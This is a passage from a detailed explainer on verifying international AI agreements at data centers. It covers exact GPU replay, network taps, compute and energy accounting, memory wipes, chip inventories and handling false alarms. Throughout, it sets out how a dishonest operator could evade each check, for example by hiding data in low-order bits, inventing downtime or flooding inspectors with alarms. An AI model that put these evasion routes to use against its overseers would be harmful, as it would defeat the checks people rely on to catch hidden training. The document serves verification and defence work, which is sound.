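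A better remedy is to make the replay exact. In his study of bit-exact replay, Cankaya found that the differences between runs mostly aren't random. Two runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when he kept the GPU model, the software, the settings and the number of requests in each batch the same. The exceptions came from a few programs in which the GPU adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. An operator that avoids those programs has to record five things:

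- the type of GPU
- the exact model
- how the work was divided among the GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it adds one number per step.

The inspector doesn't need the same GPUs as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. He tested it on a small language model, mostly one block at a time, and compared the results with those of several NVIDIA GPUs. In one test, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

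If replay is exact, a single wrong token fails the check, and the operator can no longer hide messages by choosing between near-ties. The rounding also reveals how many requests the GPU processed together, at least where different batch sizes produce different rounding. This makes it harder to hide extra work among the declared requests. But the seeds would have to come from something like the joint coin flip, because an operator that picks its own seeds could try several and send whichever reply carries its message.

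These results are strong evidence that exact replay is possible for inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Cankaya did not test training, where programs are more likely to add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Programs can instead add them in a fixed order, and developers of some leading models already prefer this because it makes training more stable and easier to reproduce.

### What engineers have built so far

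Much of the hardware is already sold for other purposes, but nobody appears to have assembled the whole system. The table summarizes the position that Cankaya and the gateway's designers describe.

| Part | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps and splitters | In commercial use; the German stock exchange has used 60 devices to record trading traffic |
| Active warden | Built on a programmable switch; no version yet in fixed circuits |
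| Complete gateway | Specified, with a slow simulation in software |
| Exact replay of inference | Works in tests on NVIDIA GPUs |
| Closed facility with three clusters | Specified only |
| Taps on the fast network between GPUs | Feasibility at full scale still uncertain |

The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. The existing warden has handled links of that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want outside experts to attack it.

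The meaning of "hashing all network traffic" is not yet settled. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, lists several options, from hashing whole packets with their headers to hashing the contents alone. The gateway hashes only the contents, because its warden rewrites the headers. It is also unclear how much of a center's traffic has nothing to do with the work itself, which matters because any maintenance command that an inspector can't recompute could hide a message. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only inference.

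Cankaya also considers replacing the closed facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the data. Such proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Because the inspector needs only a sample, 100 GPUs could still produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the requests were false. But these proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce a GPU's rounding, so they can't yet replace an exact replay.

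### The same design on a shared supercomputer

The gateway was designed for language-model services, where customers send short requests and get short replies. LUMI's users log in, run their own programs and download large result files. The gateway could hash these files, but the rest of the system would suit LUMI less well.

Replaying a large simulation would be harder to organize than replaying a language model's answers. A language model usually answers a request with a small group of GPUs, and an inspector can repeat one request on its own. In a simulation on 2,000 GPUs, each part depends on results from its neighbors, so repeating one hour of it takes 2,000 GPU-hours. Cankaya suggests that the closed facility might fill only three racks. If it had 64 GPUs, repeating that hour would take about 31 hours, and the simulation might not fit in their memory.

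The recomputed results might not match the originals either. Scientific programs come from many research groups, which often have little reason to make every run identical. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested much simpler programs, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs on one machine agreed exactly, but some programs' results changed with the batch size, and one program gave slightly different results on two common types of processor. In a weather simulation, such differences grow until the two runs predict different weather. An inspector could limit this growth by replaying short stretches from saved states, but would probably still have to tolerate some mismatch in the last digits.

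That tolerance could let out far more than a language model's near-ties do. Suppose a simulation produces a terabyte of results as 32-bit numbers, and the inspector ignores the last 4 bits of each:

```
1 terabyte ÷ 4 bytes = 250 billion numbers
250 billion × 4 bits = 1,000 billion bits = 125 gigabytes
```

An eighth of the file could then hold a secretly trained model. The center could round off those bits before the file leaves, and scientists would lose little, since digits that change from run to run contain almost no useful information. Files that users have encrypted themselves are harder to check because encrypted data look random, so an inspector can't tell results from a stolen model unless the user hands over the key.

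Some simulations are also secret. The closed facility could in principle check a classified program and release only a verdict, but a weapons laboratory would have to load its program onto a machine that a foreign government had supplied. The laboratory would probably refuse, and Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter in such a case. If the agreement exempted secret work, the operator in version B could declare that its 2,000 GPUs were doing secret work.

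Without an exemption, the operator in version B would still have to produce results for its supposed simulation. It could run the simulation on another machine or reuse results from an old simulation. The inspector could make reuse harder by giving each large job a new random number to use in its starting conditions. This would work better for weather forecasts than for calculations that have to start from exact measurements, because centers often run forecasts many times with slightly different starting conditions.

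But all these checks cover only declared work and the traffic it produces. The gateway doesn't restrict hidden messages going in, and with a tap only at the edge of the center, the hidden training run could finish normally and leave its model on the center's disks. The operator would then have to get the model out or use it inside the building. To monitor training directly, the inspector would need taps on the much faster network between the GPUs, or a way to account for the GPUs' time and memory.

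For some purposes it wouldn't need to do either. A company that secretly tests sixteen training methods needs to get only four bits out of the building to identify the best one.

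## Finding work that never enters the records

Replay can show that an entry in the operator's records is false, but only if there is an entry to check. In version A of the 8,000-GPU example, the operator declares 2,000 GPUs idle for 30 days and secretly trains a model on them, so the inspector has no job record to replay.

Unrecorded work can take place on declared chips, on undeclared chips inside a declared building, or in a building the inspected state has kept secret. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations in several places can add up to a large one, so they suggest setting a stricter limit for each check, such as half the overall limit.

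The operator's telemetry helps mainly with declared chips, because it commits the operator to a claim about what each chip was doing. For undeclared chips in a declared building, the operator can offer little more than its own inventory. Its telemetry does not help with secret buildings.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that a center had and subtracts those that verified work explains. For version A, the sum is:

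```
available:    8,000 GPUs × 720 hours = 5.76 million chip-hours
explained:    6,000 GPUs × 720 hours = 4.32 million chip-hours
unexplained:                           1.44 million chip-hours
```

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the entries, and the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. In version A, the remaining chip-hours exactly match the hidden run, so the operator has to prove that the 2,000 GPUs were idle.

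Electricity is one way to test that claim. Suppose that a busy GPU, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one 0.15, and leave cooling aside:

```
declared:  6,000 × 1 kW + 2,000 × 0.15 kW = 6.3 MW
actual:    8,000 × 1 kW                   = 8.0 MW
```

A sealed meter would read 27% more than the declaration implies. (The servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured drew more when idle, about 0.22 kilowatts per GPU, which is why the gap was slightly smaller in the earlier calculation.)

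With a measurement uncertainty of 2%, the inspector couldn't distinguish a gap below 126 kilowatts from measurement error. Each GPU doing unrecorded work adds 0.85 kilowatts, so about 150 of them could go undetected. They would need some 400 days to do the work of the hidden run, which may be slow enough for the inspector to tolerate. But 20 such centers could together hide 3,000 GPUs, and advances in distributed training are making it easier to train one model across separate sites.

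An operator doesn't have to account for the hours when a GPU is broken or under maintenance, so a dishonest operator can hide work by exaggerating how many GPUs are out of service. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the example center would replace 36 a year. Servers also stop for updates and for faults that a restart fixes, so the number out of service will sometimes be higher. But an operator that reports 400 GPUs out of service all month should be able to show the inspector 400 GPUs that are switched off.

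Double counting is harder to check. If a job crashes on its ninth day and resumes from a copy saved on the eighth, the center did use a day of chip time that produced nothing. A dishonest operator can invent such crashes. It can also run a simulation once and declare it as two jobs, both of which would pass a replay. Giving each large job its own random number, as described earlier, would make that harder. An operator can also claim that a job took ten hours when it needed eight. Rerunning a sample of jobs on the same machines would show how long they take.

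A more serious problem is that the 2% covers only the meter, while the calculation also assumes that the inspector knows how much power the declared work should use. If the operator can run that work on 0.28 kilowatts less per GPU than the inspector expects, the 6,000 declared GPUs free up 1.7 megawatts, enough to power the hidden run without changing the total.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work this could allow on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. A multiplication or addition in 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values involved. An operation in 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the operator's declared 16-bit work uses the least energy but the inspector has to allow for the most, the difference is enough to run about two hidden 8-bit operations for each declared operation.

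Hidden work is measured here as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. If the inspector has only the power readings, the upper limit is 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case gives the operator every advantage at once and assumes the hidden work uses only as much energy as multiplying by zero, which would train nothing. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid a share of at least 0.41.

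With the tightest restrictions they considered, which include rerunning the declared work under the same conditions to measure its actual energy use, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same share applied to the example center, hidden work equivalent to about 470 GPUs could go undetected, three times as much as the meter's error alone allows. Energy accounting is therefore good at exposing a crude version of the hidden run, but a careful operator could defeat it unless the inspector can also rerun declared jobs.

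Measuring each GPU separately detects hidden training much better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around a GPU's supply cable and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The detector learned only from the permitted states, idling and inference, so nobody had to guess how a cheater would disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but at that rate 2,000 GPUs would produce more than 200 false alarms an hour.

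An operator can switch off a GPU that has no work for a month. *notes on software based compute usage verification* starts from the simplest case, in which someone visits a data center to confirm that the GPUs are off or destroyed. For version A, the inspector could disconnect the 250 idle servers and seal their power switches. An operator that refused would have to explain why it needed idle machines to stay on.

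### Memory challenges and memory wipes

A hidden training run also needs memory to store its model. The inspector can fill a machine's memory with random numbers, then check that they are still there by asking for some of them back. If the machine can return any number on request, and can't have fetched it from elsewhere or recalculated it, its memory has no room for a model.

Cankaya distinguishes two uses of such timed questions. A memory challenge can confirm that a machine holds the data the operator claims, such as a declared model. A memory wipe fills all the available space, erasing whatever was there. In version A, the 2,000 idle GPUs could hold the inspector's random numbers all month, with little burden on an honest operator. If the inspector asked for some of them every few seconds, the operator would have little time to swap in a model and train it.

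The inspector has to use response times to rule out help from a disk or another server. By Cankaya's figures, a computer's main memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds (millionths of a second), a very fast disk in several microseconds, and another server on a fast network in one or two. An inspector's device next to the server could in principle distinguish these response times, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this for two neighboring servers. Without such a device, the inspector has to disconnect the machine from the network during the test or fill the memory of every connected machine at once.

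*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how Amodo Design, the engineering company that studied traffic hashing, has been testing memory wipes on real hardware. A rack of servers might hold 500 terabytes, and sending enough random numbers to fill it would take two to three hours over a standard 400-gigabit link. The inspector therefore sends only a short starting number, and the machine calculates the rest.

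This creates an opportunity to cheat, because the operator could leave the memory empty and calculate each number when the inspector asks for it. To prevent this, Amodo's method builds each number from several earlier ones:

```
number = hash(its position, earlier number 1, earlier number 2, ...)
```

Recalculating a missing number means recalculating a long series of others first. The company allowed a millisecond for each answer. In that time its processor could calculate 40,900 hashes, so the program stored only numbers that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

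The machine has to discard most of the numbers it calculates because they fail this test. Filling 130 gigabytes as a single block would take 61 hours, since the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks and working on them in parallel is much faster. By scaling up its measurements, the company estimates 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, not counting the disks. That estimate replaced earlier results that had left out part of the security requirement.

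Disks take the longest to wipe. The drive Amodo tested was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 when the company filled it completely. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Doing so once a month would take up over 3% of a center's time, compared with about 0.1% for a wipe that skipped the disks. Writing to several disks at once might help, but the company has not tested this yet.

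Some memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the program doing the wiping. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, the program erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of the attached disk. Amodo expects to get the unwiped part below one gigabyte on larger machines. If each of the example center's 1,000 servers has a gigabyte unwiped, the total is about a terabyte. The operator could split the one-terabyte model from the earlier example across that memory and reassemble it afterwards.

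On a shared machine like LUMI, the central storage holds files that researchers want to keep for years, so nobody could wipe it every month. The operator could hide a partly trained model there under an ordinary file name. Wipes would work at a shared center only if the inspector also controlled what passed between the servers and the storage, perhaps with network taps. They look more practical for a company's language-model service, whose servers could reload an approved model after each wipe.

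### Undeclared chips in a declared building

Compute accounting for declared chips can balance while 2,000 undeclared GPUs run in the next room. A power meter would miss them if they had an unmetered supply, such as a generator, so the inspector also has to count the chips.

An inventory starts with the operator's list of serial numbers. If the inspector chooses ten servers from the list and asks to see them, the check can show that listed servers are missing but can never select an unlisted one. The inspector should therefore also choose places on the floor and look up whatever is there. Suppose 250 unlisted servers stand among the 1,000 declared ones. Ten random positions would include at least one of them with a probability of:

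```
1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%
```

This works only if the inspector can enter every room. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data center's design for hidden rooms, including during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the accused set out dummy servers with the makers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm in advance who will be present, look for altered stickers and test whether the machines work. A signed statement from a running chip would be stronger evidence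 than a sticker, though attestation has limits too.

They also propose that the inspector choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. As with the sealed housings, requesting ten chips would probably be enough to expose an owner that had sent a quarter of its GPUs abroad. The short deadline makes it hard to fly a chip back in time, but the method would not reveal chips moved to a secret building in the same city.

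A count goes out of date when equipment arrives or leaves, so inspectors need to monitor what goes in and out. As a precedent, the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let American inspectors stay at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and gave the other side similar rights at a plant in Utah. Inspectors on both sides could examine departing vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Cankaya wants similar monitoring of a data center's perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they handle inside.

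Servers are much smaller than missiles, and a center receives ordinary deliveries all the time. Suppose the operator brings in 250 undeclared servers labeled as storage equipment. If each crate holds one server and guards open a random 5% of all crates, they will almost certainly find at least one. If the operator packs ten servers into each of 25 trucks and the guards search 5% of the trucks, their chance of finding any falls to 72%. The guards should sample crates rather than trucks.

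Cameras can cover the times when no inspector is present. UN inspectors in Iraq used remotely controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could now replace a live picture with an AI-generated one. They recommend cameras that carry their own cryptographic identity and are placed so that each is in view of another. During a live inspection, the inspector can also ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. If laser scanners were placed around the racks, the operator would have to forge a different kind of signal as well.

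### Undeclared buildings

The IAEA's checks on declared sites in Iraq missed a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for secret data centers without the inspected state's permission, and an obvious way to evade each.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state could avoid it |
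|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling units, deliveries of computers, waste heat | Building underground, or releasing the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity data | A large load that nothing declared explains | Putting the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chip imports than the declared centers need | Making chips at home, or using older ones |
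| Financial records | Unusually large purchases of AI hardware | Buying through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Sites and activities that outsiders can't see | Employing few people and keeping them isolated |

Satellite images and electricity data are better at finding large sites than small ones. With the power figures used above, 100,000 busy GPUs draw 100 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to conceal. The 2,000 GPUs in the hidden run draw 2 megawatts, no more than many factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, but Baker and colleagues class satellite images only as a supplement. An image can give inspectors a reason to ask for a visit, but they have to establish what the building is for during the visit itself.

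Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so an inspector could count the chips at the factory and follow them from there. They add that distributed training could let a state spread the work across many small sites, which would be harder to find, but that it wouldn't reduce the number of chips the state needs.

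Even small gaps in chip tracking would matter, however. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 GPUs in 2024. Losing track of 1% of them would leave 15,000 to 20,000 unaccounted for, several times as many as the hidden run used. Inspectors would also have to locate chips sold before tracking began. Sales records would only partly help because many chips pass through distributors and small resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low.

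Chips could also help show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 200 kilometers away. NVIDIA is developing such a system. An operator could still fake a chip's location by extracting its signing key or taking over one of the trusted servers. A chip that is switched off or in a secret building would not reply. This wouldn't reveal its location, but the chip would go on a list of those that owners have to present for inspection.

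People may be the best source of information about a secret site. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work could cover every kind of violation, but they are unsure how reliable these would be. Published contributor lists for leading models name 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%, and probably less in practice, because a state would choose those least likely to talk. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data center.

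Wasil and colleagues point to the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three shared $83 million. American law protected them from their employer, but an engineer at a secret government data center would be reporting the government that makes the laws. A reward might be worth little to that engineer without a safe way to leave the country.

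A state could also stop its employees from contacting the inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that meeting an inspector doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Employees could recognize a false declaration only if they knew what their employer had declared. Baker and colleagues propose letting them see some of those declarations in confidence.

Governments can gather intelligence without the inspected state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Countries without strong agencies would have to decide whether to believe those that have them. These methods can also reinforce one another. A state that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, whose employees could also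 reveal it.

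## Choosing an arrangement and settling discrepancies

Two governments that wanted to try inspection might start with one shared supercomputer, such as LUMI, on which many research groups run simulations and train models. They could accept the operator's logs as they are or add stronger checks.

An operator can deceive an inspector by falsifying data as the system collects it, editing stored data, or running unrecorded work. The table compares five arrangements, and its second column shows how far each one addresses these methods. "Sealed collectors" are meters and similar instruments that the inspector owns and installs in tamper-indicating enclosures at the racks or servers.

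| Arrangement | Effect on the three kinds of deception | What the inspector learns | Time and cost | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs alone | Prevents none of them; early hashes would expose most later editing | Users, programs and schedules | Available at once; about $2 to post hashes of 100,000 entries | Whether any entry was true when the operator wrote it |
| Logs and an inspector's meter on the building | Prevents false or edited power readings; exposes unrecorded work that adds noticeably to the load | The building's power use from moment to moment | No published estimate | Recognizing training among simulations |
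| Logs and sealed collectors | Prevents false or edited readings of whatever the collectors measure; exposes much unrecorded work on the machines they cover | The power pattern of each job and, close to the chip, perhaps details of a model | No published estimate; housings for whole servers still need designing | How well training can imitate a simulation |
| Chip attestation | Prevents false or edited statements about a chip's software if the keys stay secret; does little about chips that don't reply | Chip identities and hashes of software | Already in some chips; one to three years for add-on devices, two to five for new chips | Resistance to an operator that can open the servers |
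| Taps with replay | Exposes edited traffic and, by sampling, false job records; misses work that sends nothing out of the building | Hashes and verdicts | Cankaya aims for weeks or months; storage of up to €22.5 million for 100,000 GPUs | The complete system, and exact replay of training and large simulations |

The times and costs are the least reliable part of the table. The lead times for add-on devices and new chips are Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates, and "weeks or months" is only a design goal.

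Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept added equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000, 1% would leave $3,000 per server, or $3 million for a center with 1,000 servers. Power meters would probably fit within that budget. Ten resident inspectors, at perhaps $150,000 each a year, would use up the $3 million in two years, which is one reason Cankaya wants to automate as much of the inspection as possible.

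The best choice depends mainly on what the agreement forbids. If it limits the size of training runs, the inspector needs to know roughly what kind of work each group of machines did, and how much. For a machine like LUMI, the best combination at present is probably job records that the operator commits to every hour, a sealed meter on each rack, and reruns of randomly chosen jobs while the inspector watches. A single meter on the building is a sensible first step because it reveals little about anyone's research, though it might well miss training that the operator declared as a simulation.

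If the agreement regulates which models a center may run, power readings are little help because a banned model and a permitted one can draw the same power, so the inspector needs attestation or replay. Attestation is quicker to start using, since many GPUs already support it, but its value depends on who made the chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there have been few Chinese orders for NVIDIA's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under license, as China tries to build its own. An American inspector at a future Chinese center may therefore find that most of the chips carry a Chinese maker's certificate.

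An operator with secrets may prefer to let software do the checking, because a human inspector remembers what he or she sees, while both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will output only the agreed result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. The inspector may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons may contain some of that information, and a developer that saw the test in advance could train the model to pass it.

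Harack thinks the protected areas in today's chips are probably good enough to start with for commercial models. But their makers did not design them to resist a great power, and he would not rely on them against the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee. It would check data against earlier hashes, much as Cankaya's closed facility would.

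The two governments also have to decide whether the center may train a model jointly with another center. Cankaya would treat each center separately and require its operator to be able to explain the traffic entering and leaving it, but joint training sends so much data between sites that capturing all of it would be expensive. He suggests tapping the fibers and recording a random sample of the traffic, so that the operator can't predict which link the inspector will examine. Until such a system exists, a first agreement could prohibit joint training at the inspected center.

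### What the operator's records are still good for

Every arrangement in the table except perhaps attestation still uses the operator's job records, because the inspector needs a claim to test. The records identify the racks that supposedly ran a simulation, the program to rerun and the chip-hours to add up. They don't have to be trustworthy for this, only early and specific. An inspector can check almost nothing in an entry like "Research computing, 2,000 GPUs, March", but can check several details in one that lists the program file's hash, the exact servers and the start time. Under the American safeguard plans of the 1990s, officials had a right to such logs but little independent evidence to compare them with.

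The records are still useful for catching users who run forbidden programs. A state that signs an agreement becomes responsible for what visiting scientists do on its machines, and a tool like SIREN could help an honest operator find and report such a program before an inspector finds it.

Operator telemetry is most valuable where a government supervises companies under its own laws. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. These providers would protect models from theft, record each customer's computing use, verify customers' identities and the kind of work they ran, and in some cases cut off customers that broke the rules. Airlines already play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they work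 to prevent money laundering.

Providers already have most of the data they would need, since they collect it for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think this data is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the amount of computation. Providers can't use it to determine which data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, because that requires access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues' main example is a US executive order that had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The reporting requirements ended in January 2025, but the argument for using providers doesn't depend on that order.

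This works better than international inspection for two reasons. The suspect is usually the customer, who can't alter the provider's readings. If the provider falsifies them, the government, unlike a foreign inspector, can send auditors, question employees under oath and prosecute.

The first advantage disappears when the provider is also the developer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, and they want the rules to cover a company's use of its own machines. They do not settle how to make the classification of work hard to evade, and they warn that developers may move to countries with looser oversight. Laws in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) concludes that such reports do not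 replace outside verification.

### A warning signal or a full account

People disagree about how much detail an inspector needs. Cankaya wants evidence specific enough to identify every piece of AI work, down to a single pass of data through a model. He thinks coarse measures, such as the total computation used in training or the share of a center's work that is training, give too little information to check compliance with rules on how companies may develop and use their models. Detailed evidence would also let an inspector check new rules without new hardware.

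A commenter on his draft accepted this as a long-term aim but thought it too ambitious for now. The commenter would use telemetry that cloud companies already collect to label each piece of work as training, inference or "potentially training". The last label would prove nothing by itself but would trigger an inspection. Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a supplement to other checks. The commenter would make it the main early warning, because it is cheap and inspectors could have it soon. (The commenter disclosed a small stake, having applied to work on a related method of detecting training.)

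The commenter has the better case if the rule limits the size of training runs, since "this is probably a big training run" is close to what the inspector wants to know. Cankaya is right that the label is nearly useless for rules about particular models. But under either rule, a dishonest operator could forge its telemetry to look like inference, so the inspection would never start. Classifying the work from sealed meters on the racks would avoid that problem and keep most of the advantage in cost and speed.

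Another commenter raised a different objection to Cankaya's approach, arguing that exact replay places a heavy burden on honest users. Every component has to repeat its calculations exactly, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs and the software that prepares the data. If even one component doesn't, the replay won't match the original, and any update may cause this. The burden would give developers a reason to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

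Cankaya answered with his results on inference. The critic accepted them but still objected for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and an inspector can't easily check one in isolation. Cankaya would begin with inference and audit finished models until methods for training are ready. Such an audit would not help with a model that the operator never declared. The critic's objection is also stronger for a shared supercomputer, where many research groups bring their own programs, than for a company running one model.

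### How many alarms are real

Any classifier will sometimes flag honest work. Suppose a center completes 10,000 honest runs a year and hides five forbidden ones, and the inspector's test flags 0.1% of honest runs and 87% of hidden ones. The combined power test performed roughly this well in simulation against one of the two disguises that were hardest to detect.

```
false alarms:  10,000 × 0.1%       = 10
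real alarms:   5 × 87%             = 4.35
share real:    4.35 ÷ (10 + 4.35)  ≈ 30%
```

So about 70% of the alarms are false, even though the test clears 999 of every 1,000 honest runs, because honest runs outnumber hidden ones by 2,000 to one. With only one hidden run a year, about 8% of alarms would be real, and at an honest center none would be. The share of real alarms is also sensitive to small errors in the test. If the test flagged 0.15% of honest runs instead of 0.1%, the center would have 15 false alarms and the share would fall to about 22%.

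The number of alarms reveals little by itself. If false alarms occur independently, an honest center that averages ten a year will have 14 or more in about one year in seven. The inspector therefore has to investigate them individually, but 14 alarms a year is only about one every 26 days, and a second check can separate them well. Suppose that a watched rerun clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones:

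```
false alarms left:  10 × 10%            = 1
real alarms left:   4.35 × 90%          ≈ 3.9
share real:         3.9 ÷ (1 + 3.9)     ≈ 80%
```

The two checks need to make different mistakes. If a weather model sets off the power test because its power use rises and falls in the same rhythm as training, a second test for that rhythm will flag it too. The inspector would do better to look at something else, such as the program's results or the contents of its memory.

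A few programs may also cause most of the false alarms. If one weather model causes eight of the ten, the inspector will be tempted to exempt it. The operator could then train its hidden model under the weather model's name.

An operator could also produce false alarms on purpose. Commenters on Cankaya's draft worried that a cheater would let them accumulate until the inspector stopped taking alarms seriously. In this example, 50 extra alarms from honest programs that resemble training would reduce the share of alarms that are real to about 7%, and the operator would break no rule by running those programs. If the inspector could investigate only 20 alarms a year, it would have to pick them at random from about 64 and would examine only one or two of the real ones. The agreement should therefore let the inspector charge the operator for extra investigations, or require programs that often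 cause alarms to run on racks with closer monitoring.

### When the operator pleads malfunction

An operator can usually offer an innocent explanation for an alarm, and sometimes it will be true. A software update may have changed a program's rhythm, a technician may have broken a seal while replacing a fan, the network may have lost an hour of hashes, or the inspector's meter may be faulty. Accepting every explanation would remove the deterrent, but Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a deliberate violation would quickly end the agreement. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

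He proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. They would also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure and investigation, that reliably attributes a mismatch to either error or malice. One critic called this the least developed part of the design and doubted that engineers could fix it, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later procedure can establish. That objection holds if the two sides only argue about the original alarm, but it is weaker if each step produces new evidence.

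For example, suppose the operator of the center declares a simulation while 2,000 GPUs train a model. On the ninth day, the meters on those racks raise an alarm. The operator has 24 hours to explain it and must leave the job's saved files untouched. It replies that the simulation has an unusual rhythm. The inspector has held a hash of the declared program since the day the job started, so the operator can't now substitute a program that better fits its explanation.

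The operator then runs that program on the same racks for an hour while inspectors watch. If the power pattern matches the earlier one, the inspectors can close the case with reasonable confidence. If it doesn't, the operator may say that the center has updated a library since the job began. The agreement should therefore require the center to keep old versions of its software for as long as inspectors may ask for a rerun. If the old versions don't reproduce the pattern either, a closed facility could examine the job's saved files, which ought to contain a half-finished simulation. The operator could have prepared such files only by running the simulation somewhere.

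Without deadlines, the operator could spend the remaining three weeks discussing the first step while the training finished. The two sides also need to agree in advance on who judges disputes. A third country could fill this role if the meters use public-key signatures.

Some failures will never have an explanation, so the agreement needs to limit their number. Suppose a joint trial shows that one job in 1,000 loses its data through a genuine fault, and the inspector asks for the data from 3,200 random jobs a year. An honest operator would fail to produce the data about three times a year and would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing ten or more times, so the two sides might agree to treat ten failures in a year as a violation. But an operator that falsely blamed faults for missing data from another 0.1% of its jobs would reach that limit in only about one year in nine.

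The inspector should choose which jobs to check, and both sides should agree on the allowance for faults before inspections begin. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that his design seems to let the operator control both the sampling and that allowance, which it could exploit. Cankaya aims to classify every discrepancy as error or malice, which is probably too ambitious, so the agreement also needs a rule for unresolved cases. Closer monitoring of the racks involved would be a reasonable default, because it puts little burden on an honest operator and makes the same excuse harder to use again.

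### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement in force appears to give one country the right to inspect another's computing centers for forbidden AI work. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the published results concern communication.

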